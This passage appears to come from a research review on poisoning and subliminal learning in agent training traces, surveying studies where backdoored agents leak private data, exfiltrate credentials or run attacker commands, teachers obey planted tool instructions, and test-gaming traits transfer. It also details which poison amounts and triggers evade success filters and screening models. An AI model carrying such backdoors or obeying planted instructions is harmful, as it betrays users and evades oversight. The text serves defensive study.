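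Reading the traces more carefully did not help. A language model checked all 1,200 for any hint of destructive intent and removed one, and the students trained on the rest averaged 41.8%. The visible actions in the biased teacher's remaining traces were milder than those in the format-matched set, so a student that copied them would have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the bias, and they suggest that no particular feature of the text may have done so.

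### How close this is to ordinary training

Developers commonly remove a prompt before training. A comment on *Broadening the training set for alignment* points out that Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment both prompt a model with written principles and then fine-tune it on the output, so that it behaves as if it had read the principles. The same could happen with the hints that make impossible coding tasks solvable in SWE-Bench++, if the developer deletes them before training. These prompts are benign, unlike one that encourages hacking. But an instruction to pass the tests at all costs could enter an agent's prompt without any bad intent, and could still influence the model after it is removed. The researchers who ran the perfect-labels experiment nevertheless think that the mechanism they studied is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

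For subliminal learning, the relationship between teacher and student matters most. In *Marathoner*, a Qwen student learns from Kimi K3. The two models have different starting points, so hidden transfer is less likely, although the student can still copy visible habits. When a model trains on its own fresh traces, the teacher has no trait that the student lacks. The risk is higher when the teacher is a changed copy of the student. The Hy-Embodied team used such a teacher when it had a model that had been through reinforcement learning generate traces for an earlier version of the same model. If reinforcement learning had given the later version a tendency to game tests, some of that tendency might have passed to the earlier one through correct answers. This is an inference from the subliminal learning experiments, and nobody reported it in that model.

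The experimental conditions probably exaggerate the effect. Dang and colleagues trained their students on 64 to 245 traces and nothing else, so there was no other data to counteract the bias. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they trained a small adapter, not when they updated all the model's weights. Developers also don't usually start with a teacher they have deliberately made destructive.

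A trait that transfers between models may last. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained each model in a chain on the outputs of the one before, and all three chains still expressed the original trait after ten generations. A model that validates outputs may also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained with GRPO on their own outputs, yet some acquired a hidden preference from the model that scored them. The results were uneven, and one pair of traits transferred to one student but not to another.

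### Controls that would separate the explanations

For the perfect-labels experiment, a developer could generate two sets of honest traces on matched problems, one under a neutral prompt and the other under a prompt that encourages hacking. Each set would come in three versions: with the original reasoning, with reasoning rewritten by an unrelated model, and with the answers alone. The developer would train two kinds of student on each version, one from the model that generated the traces and one from a different model family. Training would use no system prompt, and each condition would be run several times.

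If visible reasoning causes the extra hacking, the effect should appear in both families and disappear when the reasoning is removed. If subliminal learning causes it, the effect should remain in the answers-only version, but mainly for the student that shares the teacher's starting point. If the effect disappears once the problems are matched, that would point to selection. A faithful rewrite would remove the teacher's wording but keep its ideas, including any open discussion of gaming the tests, so comparing the rewritten version with the answers-only version would show how much the ideas matter.

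The deletion experiment needs a control for the filter. The developer could take traces from the reversible-action teacher and keep only those for requests that survived in the biased teacher's set, in the same numbers. If a student trained on these traces became destructive, it could only have learned that behaviour from the pattern of requests. If it stayed cautious while the biased teacher's student did not, the destructive tendency would have to have been passed on through how the biased teacher wrote its plans. Establishing either result would probably take dozens of runs, because the results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three runs.

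## Whether poisoned traces pass a success filter

A success filter screens out poisoning only when it makes the task fail. If an attacker's addition doesn't affect the result, poisoned attempts pass as often as clean ones, so by Russo's odds rule the filter leaves the share of poisoned traces unchanged.

Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 attempts, an attacker has tampered with 50 of them, and 60% of the clean attempts pass. If the tampering doesn't affect whether an attempt passes, the filter keeps 30 poisoned traces and 570 clean ones, so 5% of the data is still poisoned. If the tampering makes 98% of the poisoned attempts fail, about one poisoned trace remains.

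*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the same two kinds of harm in coding agents. Some harm ends the task, for instance by destroying the files it depends on. Other harm happens alongside the task, and the agent still finishes normally. With enough poisoned examples, the models in the study learned both kinds about equally well. A success filter therefore limits which kind of harm an attacker can teach through validated traces, but an attacker who is content with the second kind loses little.

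An attacker who can edit traces after validation doesn't have to pass the filter unless the developer repeats the check. Syros and colleagues, for example, started with about 2,400 traces of correctly solved tasks and then added the poison.

### Attacks on the traces and on the teacher's surroundings

In *Malice in Agentland*, released in October 2025 and since revised, Boisvert and colleagues tested attackers with three kinds of access. One supplies some of the training traces, another supplies the base model, and a third controls part of the environment where a teacher collects traces. In the main experiments, the attacker wanted the agent to leak private information while continuing the user's task.

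The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent helps simulated customers by calling tools, for example to change an order. In WebArena, it completes tasks on imitation websites. For τ-Bench, a teacher model attempted 500 retail tasks ten times each, and the researchers kept only the successful traces, about 4,000. They then poisoned different numbers of training examples and measured how often the student model leaked information when the trigger was present.

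The effect appeared abruptly. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples and worked 1% of the time with 80, but it worked 97% of the time with 100, or 2.5% of the data. The web training set consisted of 45,000 single steps instead of whole traces. On that set, the attack began to have some effect at 225 poisoned steps and worked 99% of the time at 454, or 1% of the data.

The poisoned students were still useful. A student with 7 billion parameters completed 22.6% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning, 35.4% after training on data that was 5% poisoned, and 41.7% after training on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned students as matching clean ones, but in their detailed τ-Bench results the poisoned student scored two to seven points lower than its clean counterpart in all six comparisons. A developer who compared the poisoned student with the original model would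 see a large improvement, and could notice the gap only by training a second student on data known to be clean.

In the τ-Bench version of environment poisoning, a tool the teacher used returned instructions the attacker had planted, and 200 of the 4,000 resulting traces were poisoned. The student then leaked information in every trial.

In the web version, traces had to pass two stages of model judging. Copies of Llama-3.1-70B explored the websites, and every four steps another copy inferred a goal the explorer could have been pursuing. Another copy then scored how well the trace fit that goal, and the pipeline kept the traces with high scores. About 54,000 samples passed, including 1,242 poisoned ones. A student model trained on these samples leaked information in 92% of trials, and its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 0.6% to 16.3%.

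These judges were more lenient than hidden tests, because they checked each trace against a goal that a model had inferred from that same trace. The experiment shows that poisoned traces can pass such a pipeline in sufficient numbers, but it doesn't give their pass rate, because Boisvert and colleagues report how many poisoned samples survived but not how many the judges removed.

In both environment experiments, the student saw the same planted instructions during testing that the teacher had obeyed. Students without the poisoned training obeyed them 17% of the time in τ-Bench and 41% in WebArena. The poisoned training raised these rates to 100% and 92%, so it strengthened an existing weakness.

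### An attack that a success filter would catch

Boisvert and colleagues also tried an attack that diverted web agents from their tasks to a site the attacker controlled. It worked in 69% of trials, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Agents completed roughly 15% under the information-leak attack with the same share of poisoned data.

The agent stayed on course in 31% of trials. These trials can account for almost all of the remaining successes, since 31% of 15% is about 5%, so agents that followed the diversion probably almost never finished their task. A success filter would remove most of their traces, and an attacker who knew about the filter would choose the leak instead.

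### Four screening models

A developer could add a second filter that looks for harmful content. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned datasets through four models built to flag unsafe text. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of poisoned samples the model caught, then the percentage of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

| Screening model | Edited data, web | Edited data, tool use | Poisoned environment, web | Poisoned environment, tool use |
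|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service data because real requests contain addresses and card numbers. A leak of those details uses the same words as legitimate work, and whether sharing them is harmful depends on what the customer asked for.

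Only AprielGuard gave a useful result, on the web data from the poisoned environment, where it caught 69% of the poisoned samples and flagged no clean ones. That would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples, more than the 225 at which effects began in the other web experiment. On the tool-use data, the model that caught the most poisoned traces would still miss 158 of 200 and discard half of the clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues infer from these numbers that the attacks would still work, but they didn't train student models on the screened data.

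### Rewarding success doesn't remove the backdoor

Reinforcement learning, in which the student makes fresh attempts and the developer checks each one, left the attack almost as effective in one experiment. Boisvert and colleagues took the τ-Bench student trained on 5% poisoned data and trained it further with GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding only task completion. Over three passes through the tasks, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

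Syros and colleagues found the same in coding agents. After 12 steps of GRPO on clean tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model regained most of the coding ability it had lost during poisoning, but the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the rate went from 84.1% to 83.8% after 22 steps.

The clean tasks contained no trigger, so the models never performed the attacker's behaviour during this training and GRPO could not discourage it. Including the trigger would not have been enough, because an attempt that finishes the task and also leaks information earns the same reward as one that only finishes the task. The developer would need a reward that falls when the agent does something the user didn't ask for.

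### Whether clean data repairs a compromised base model

A developer who collects every trace carefully may still start from a base model that someone else has poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues simulated this by training one model on τ-Bench data that was 50% poisoned and another on WebArena data that was 25% poisoned, then fine-tuning both on clean examples. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the τ-Bench model still leaked information in over 90% of trials. The WebArena model, which was fine-tuned on a clean version of its original poisoned data, leaked every time.

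The τ-Bench experiment was a weak test of repair because its main runs used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, one tenth of that used to plant the backdoor. The backdoor also survived a smaller set of runs that used the original rate but trained only an adapter. The WebArena result is stronger evidence because the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data.

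In their October 2026 experiment, Hu and colleagues gave the attacker much less power. The attacker could poison only the pretraining text and knew nothing about the training that followed. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. The clean data that followed consisted of about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 pairs of answers for preference training, and 200 command-line tasks for GRPO.

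The table shows how often the finished agents ran the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs. It covers two triggers, one that occurs naturally and a rare one that an attacker would have to plant. The columns for 32 attempts give the percentage of prompts on which the agent ran the command at least once.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, 1 attempt | Natural trigger, 32 attempts | Planted trigger, 1 attempt | Planted trigger, 32 attempts |
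|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 51.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

The often-quoted 92.7% success rate is for an attacker who gets 32 chances. With one chance, the largest model ran the command about half the time. Counting 32 attempts is reasonable for an agent that many people use, since the attacker needs only one success, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor works on any single user.

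For the planted trigger, a few prompts account for most of the successes. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Results also varied between training runs, ranging from 24% to 84% over 32 attempts for the middle-sized model with the natural trigger.

The clean fine-tuning didn't weaken the backdoor. The largest model ran the command on an average of 30% of prompts with the natural trigger before the fine-tuning and 92% afterwards. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, and that the planted behaviour could appear once fine-tuning taught it that format. When the trigger was removed from the planted-trigger test prompts, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

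The attack also depended on how the poisoned documents were written. When a different style of document made up the same share of the text, the largest model's rate with the natural trigger was 3.2% instead of 92.7%, so controlling 0.1% of the pretraining text doesn't guarantee a lasting backdoor.

Some further training does remove backdoors. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, consider a defender who doesn't know what an attacker planted. The defender first teaches the model a new backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest.

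When a model carried up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Even after successful repairs, one model's internal activity still partly reflected the original trigger, though the trigger no longer affected its behaviour. The method is promising, but Huang and colleagues tested it on only one model and in one agent environment.

This repair used examples designed to interfere with backdoors, which a developer wouldn't get by collecting more successful traces. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on ordinary clean text slowly weakened a simple language-switching backdoor, but the agent backdoors in the experiments above survived clean training. So developers can't rely on clean, validated traces to repair a compromised model.

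### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Adding clean traces can weaken an attack that needs a certain share of the data to be poisoned, but it does little against one that needs a certain number of poisoned examples. A success filter can reduce the number of poisoned traces without reducing their share. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the number fell from 50 to 30 while the share stayed at 5%.

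Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of very different sizes, which is the best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a backdoor that makes an agent secretly send out a user's credentials. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

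Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed a backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 examples. Near this threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seeds had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

Whether the backdoor stayed hidden depended on the share of poisoned examples. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The models learned from clean examples when not to misbehave, so adding clean data can make a backdoor harder to notice.

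This experiment supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but only within a limited range. Its largest set of clean examples was only four times the size of its smallest, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean fine-tuning data a hundredfold. In Countdown-Code, the effect of the cheats seemed to depend partly on their share, although they weren't a triggered backdoor.

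The amount of poison needed differs between studies. The table compares the amounts that failed with the amounts that worked well. The percentages for Syros and colleagues are relative to the clean traces.

| Experiment | Little or no effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | 40 examples (1%) | 100 examples (2.5%) |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | fewer than 750 examples, at any share | about 1,000 examples or more |
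| Syros and colleagues, unfamiliar code | about 240 examples (10%) | about 1,200 examples (50%) |
| Hu and colleagues, largest model, natural trigger | 250 documents (0.00005%) | about 500,000 documents (0.1%) |

Hu and colleagues' runs with less poison also show that the number of poisoned documents alone doesn't predict success. They put 50,000 poisoned documents into each model's training text and tested the planted trigger. The final success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The poison's share of the training text doesn't explain this order either, since it was 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01% respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

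### Why the thresholds differ

Some triggers are easier to learn than others. In Boisvert and colleagues' web experiments, when 5% of the data was poisoned, a trigger written in ordinary language worked 98% of the time, while a random string of similar length worked 8% of the time. When 25% was poisoned, the random string worked 59% of the time.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse the trade-off mathematically for a very simple classifier. Trigger strength in their model is the distance by which the trigger shifts an input. To keep the attack equally successful as the poisoned share shrinks, the attacker needs

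strength ∝ share^(−1/2) if the classifier uses fixed features

strength ∝ share^(−1/4) if the classifier learns its own features

Cutting the share a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong in the first case, but only about three times as strong in the second. Modern networks learn their own features, so dilution hinders an attacker less than older theory suggested. But the analysis assumes unlimited data, so it deals only with the share of poisoned examples and can't explain why a fixed number would be enough. Its notion of strength also doesn't account for random strings being harder to learn as triggers than ordinary language, even though they are more unusual.

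Attack success also depends on the tasks used for testing. With 10% poison or less, Syros and colleagues' attacks sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never on unfamiliar code. Their success rate on unfamiliar code was between 33% and 63% with 25% poison, and between 84% and 95% with 50%. Boisvert and colleagues trained two models on retail tasks with 200 poisoned examples and tested them on airline tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model leaked information in 82% of trials. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in 1%, compared with 47% on retail tasks.

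Training can also repeat each poisoned example. Boisvert and colleagues trained their τ-Bench student models for five passes through the data, so 100 poisoned examples meant 500 exposures. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into the same training step, and they suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the attack.

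Larger models sometimes need less poison. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the number of poisoned examples needed for a reliable backdoor fell from 23 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters to at most 15 in one with 7 billion. But *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across models of up to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but at most 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. That Llama model was also among the most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped it from refusing harmful requests.

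Within one fixed setup, the number of poisoned examples is usually the better guide. A developer can't use it to set a safe limit, because the number needed for an attack to work changes with the model, the trigger and the behaviour.

### What remains untested at the scale of leading models

The largest model Hu and colleagues tested had 4 billion parameters. They expect leading models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with size in every configuration they tried. But they tested only three sizes, which is little evidence about models that much larger. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor that changed the tone of a model's answers worked at 12 billion parameters but failed at 70 billion.

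Leading models also go through much more training after pretraining than the models in these experiments. Their reinforcement learning used at most about 200 tasks, and Hu and colleagues left out the intermediate stage in which many developers train on selected, high-quality text. Longer training might gradually remove a backdoor, but it might also leave it intact, as the short runs did, if the trigger never appears and the harm never reduces the reward.

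These attacks all taught a model to repeat a fixed action. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether poisoned pretraining text could teach an agent to insert subtle flaws tailored to each program it edits. Such flaws could pass the tests and do more damage than a command that a monitor might recognise.

The teachers in the poisoned-environment experiments were also older models. A current teacher might ignore most planted instructions, so few poisoned traces might reach the filter. A developer could measure this safely by planting harmless instructions in its own environments, running its current teacher on tasks there, and counting how many of the affected traces pass the hidden tests.

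## How far screening and records of origin keep poison out

Poisoned traces can pass a success filter, so developers need other defences. Screening removes suspicious examples before training. Some training methods limit how far a few examples, or a single supplier, can influence the model. Records of origin help developers find and remove poisoned traces that still get through.

### How spectral signatures work

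*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a statistical screening method that later researchers often use as a benchmark. A network trained on poisoned data learns to detect the trigger because the trigger predicts the label. Poisoned examples therefore produce unusual activity inside the network, even when they look normal to a person.

Suppose an attacker adds marked pictures of aeroplanes, labelled as birds, to an image collection. The developer takes these steps:

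1. Train a network on the whole collection, including the poison.
2. For every picture with a given label, record the network's internal representation, which is a long list of numbers. Subtract the average for that label.
3. Find the direction in which these lists vary most.
4. Score each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Repeat for every label, remove the pictures with the highest scores, and train a new network on the rest.

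If R(x) is the representation of picture x and v is the direction of greatest variation, the score is

outlier score = ((R(x) − average R) · v)²

Tran and colleagues tested this screening method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures of each of ten kinds of object. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one label. In 14 of the 16 main experiments, at most ten poisoned pictures remained after screening. In the worst case 57 remained, but retraining after screening cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poison.

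The developer has to guess how many pictures are poisoned, because the method removes one and a half times that number from every label. With a guess of 250, it removes 3,750 pictures across ten labels, at least 3,500 of them clean.

Diluting the poison also weakens the method's guarantee. If ε is the poisoned share of a group and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within the clean and poisoned examples, the method provably separates them when

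(distance between their averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The method's guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 49σ apart when 250 of 100,000 are. The method may still work when the gap is smaller.

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models that write descriptions of code. They tried 28 settings against nine attacks, and the usual settings were not the best for six of the attacks. In one case, the usual settings left the attack success rate at 100%, while better ones cut it to 4.3%. They found the better settings by retraining the model and testing it with the attacker's trigger, which a real defender would not have. Recall, the share of poisoned examples a method catches, was a poor guide to whether the attack still worked afterwards.

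Agent traces are harder to screen this way because they have no labels to group them by. A developer could group them by type of task, but the greatest variation within a group might come from programming languages or tools rather than from poison.

### Judge models and rare poison

A judge model reads each trace and decides whether it contains anything harmful. It doesn't need an estimate of the amount of poison, and it can give reasons that a person can check. But it may lack information about what the user wanted or allowed. This is one reason the four screening models that Boisvert and colleagues tried missed most of the poisoned agent traces. A judge that reads traces one at a time also can't detect a pattern that exists only across many of them.

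When poison is rare, even a fairly good detector can flag more clean traces than poisoned ones. Suppose 250 of 100,000 traces are poisoned, and a detector flags 70% of the poisoned traces and 1% of the clean ones. It flags 175 poisoned traces, misses the other 75, and flags about 1,000 clean ones. Only about 15% of the flagged traces are poisoned, so a single flag is weak evidence that a supplier did anything wrong.

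The effect of the false alarms depends on what the developer does with the flagged traces. Discarding them all loses only 1% of the clean data, while investigating them at ten minutes each would take nearly 200 hours. But discarding them can skew the training data if the false alarms are concentrated in one kind of work. For instance, if the detector reacts to deletion commands, many legitimate clean-ups would be removed, and the student would be trained on fewer examples of deleting files properly.

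The 75 missed traces might be too few for an attack, since the threshold in Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use experiment was between 80 and 100. But an attacker who expected this detector could plant more.

A developer can estimate a detector's recall by planting harmless marked traces and counting how many it flags. If it flags 70 of 100, its recall for that kind of trace is probably between 60% and 78%. The detector could still miss every example of an attack that looks different from the planted traces.

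Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted preference survived eleven data-level defences. They advise combining records of the data's origin with audits of the whole dataset and of the trained model.

### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Reading the data doesn't expose a trait that passes to a student model through subliminal learning. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to detect such a trait by comparing trained models.

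The teacher produces datasets for several tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of one base model on each. Each copy's weights change as it learns the skills for its task and absorbs the trait. The skills differ between tasks, but the trait should change the weights in roughly the same way every time. The method therefore looks for the change that is most consistent across the copies.

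Suppose three datasets move the weights by 2, 6 and 10 units in a direction that represents a skill, and by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units in a direction that represents the trait. The average change is 6 for the skill and 1 for the trait, so a simple average would point mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.6 for the skill and 50 for the trait. With many directions at once, the calculation becomes

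trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average weight change)

where S is a matrix that records how the weight changes vary between datasets.

Egan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for an animal and had it generate data for ten tasks. They computed the direction from nine tasks and used it to correct a model trained on the tenth. Subtracting some or all of that model's change along the direction removed the preference with almost no loss of skill. Subtracting about five to eight times the full change damaged the model, but also made it mention the animal when answering unrelated questions. A developer could use such answers to identify the trait.

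The calculation always produces a direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret it. The direction might reflect a harmless habit, such as giving short answers. Egan and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of trait. They did not test backdoors, which may leave a less consistent mark because they act only in certain situations. The method also requires several datasets known to come from the same teacher, so it depends on records of origin.

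### Partition-and-vote training

Since screening can miss some poison, a developer may also want to limit the damage that a few examples can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and at most one vote.

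Suppose 11 models vote on what to do with a suspicious file. Eight choose to archive it and three to delete it. An attacker who adds two poisoned examples to the training data can change at most two votes, so archiving still wins by six to five. A third example could reverse the result. Ignoring ties, the guarantee is

insertions or deletions tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

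Here that is (8 − 3)/2, rounded down to 2. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong in a different part.

The guarantee covers every kind of poison, including kinds that no detector would recognise, because it assumes that one bad example gives the attacker complete control of a model. But it applies to one input at a time, and it provides little protection when the vote is close.

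Dividing the data into more parts forces an attacker to change more votes, but gives each model less training data. Levine and Feizi's method tolerated more than 500 inserted or deleted training images for at least half of the test images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, whose images are harder to classify, it tolerated nine for at least half of the test images.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the idea to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

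Each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because a single graphics processor had to run all 500 models in turn. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Using 500 versions of a very large model would multiply an already high running cost by 500. Training only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

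The guarantee also doesn't cover the base model. All 500 copies started from it, so poison in its pretraining text could affect every vote. Avoiding this would mean pretraining hundreds of models, each on a small fraction of the text.

Voting can help even when the guarantee no longer applies. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a human preference dataset, far more than the guarantee could cover. The highest attack success rate was 48.9% with a single model and 5.7% with a vote among 20 models, possibly because each model saw only a small share of the poisoned examples.

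### One model per supplier

Dividing data by content spreads a dishonest supplier's examples across all the parts. If a supplier provides 5% of 50,000 examples, each of 500 parts will contain about five of that supplier's examples, so every vote is at risk. A developer who knows where the data came from can train one model per supplier instead.

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) does this without running all the models after deployment. The suppliers' models jointly write new training answers one token at a time, and a fresh student model learns from them. In the simplest version, each possible next token's score is the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. If one model gives "delete" a probability of 60% and two others give it 2% and 3%, "delete" scores 2%. The method then scales up the scores so that they total 100%.

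Another version keeps only the changes from the base model that all the suppliers' models share. Narang and colleagues tested it with four models, all trained to classify users' requests. Depending on the test, one, two or three of them had also learned to give harmful medical advice. The students classified 86.4–87.5% of requests correctly, up from 65.8% for the base model. Between 2.5% and 5.0% of their medical answers were bad, even when three of the four models had learned to give bad advice.

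Requiring every model to agree can also remove useful behaviour that one supplier's data lacks. When Narang and colleagues required agreement from only three models, they recovered such behaviour but also let through more harmful behaviour. When three of the four models were harmful, 36 of 80 medical answers were bad.

The method works only if the suppliers are independent. One attacker could pose as several companies, and honest companies could all have distilled the same flawed teacher model. Narang and colleagues constructed the sources for their experiments instead of buying data from independent suppliers, and they did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

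### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash shows whether a file has changed, and a digital signature also shows who produced it. The producer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes three kinds of claim that a producer can sign: that a file is unchanged, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. The signature identifies who made the claim, so buyers know whom to stop trusting if it turns out to be false, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

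*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that signs models of any format or size. The OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has since turned the tool's signature format into a standard. *From Model to Trust*, a talk at the SciPy conference in July 2025, extended the approach to datasets.

A developer should sign a trace as soon as it is collected. If the developer waits to sign until the dataset is published, the signature will also cover anything an insider changed in the meantime. Buyers should check the signature immediately before training, because someone could alter the files after the download.

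Suppose an honest company collects and signs a trace in which the teacher obeyed instructions hidden on a web page. Every later check confirms that the signature is valid, but the trace is still poisoned. The signature proves only that someone with the company's key approved this exact file, and the key could have been stolen. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly warns that a signature on a model does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

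### A log for every trace

A developer needs a log for every trace to show how it was produced, because a signature on the finished dataset doesn't show this. The table lists what each log could contain.

| Record | What the developer can do with it later |
|---|---|
| Teacher model and version | Find all traces from a compromised teacher, and check whether it shares a starting point with the student |
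| Full prompt, including instructions removed before training | Find traces that the teacher wrote under an instruction to game the tests |
| Code, tool results and web pages the teacher saw | Find traces exposed to a planted instruction |
| Validator version and result | Recheck traces after someone repairs a faulty test |
| Hashes from collection and after each edit | Detect changes after validation |

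CISA recommends keeping the history of data in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that no one person can secretly change that history.

Suppose a developer learns after training that a documentation page carried hidden instructions for one week in March. If the developer logged which pages each trace included and when, it can find the 400 traces that include the page from that week, remove them and retrain the model. Otherwise, it has to discard far more data or rely on a detector that may miss some of the poison.

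A log can also be false. A supplier that distilled another company's model without permission has a reason to hide this and might describe the traces as the work of its own model or of human experts. The buyer then can't trace problems back to the real teacher or tell whether the teacher and student share a starting point, a condition that makes subliminal learning more likely. A valid signature would not show that the description is false.

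### What audits of public datasets found

Records for public datasets have often been poor. Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences listed were wrong.

A newer audit by Longpre and colleagues (2024), *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. People who repackaged the content had evidently not passed on information about its original source.

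Both audits examined documentation and licensing, not poisoning. They suggest that a developer tracing the origins of public data today would often find the necessary information missing or wrong.

### Official guidance and law

The CISA guidance from May 2025 is not legally binding. Besides the ledger, it recommends signing original datasets and having anyone who changes the data sign the new version. It also suggests that buyers require suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, but because it covers only known compromises, it leaves out the attacks that are hardest to detect.

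The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST approved in March 2025, gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks. According to the OECD, it classifies them by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and pairs each kind with defences and their limits. For generative AI, it covers attacks through suppliers and through instructions hidden in material a model reads, both of which can poison traces.

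The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to document where their training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it, with exceptions for some open models. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

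The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to track the origin of their training data and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models certainly apply in December 2026, but they require a description of the training data and not a log of every trace.

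### Testing whether provenance reduces compromise

Comparing companies that keep good records with companies that don't would be misleading. Companies with better records would probably discover more of their poisoned data, so they could appear less secure. They may also take other precautions, so any difference in poisoning might not be due to the records.

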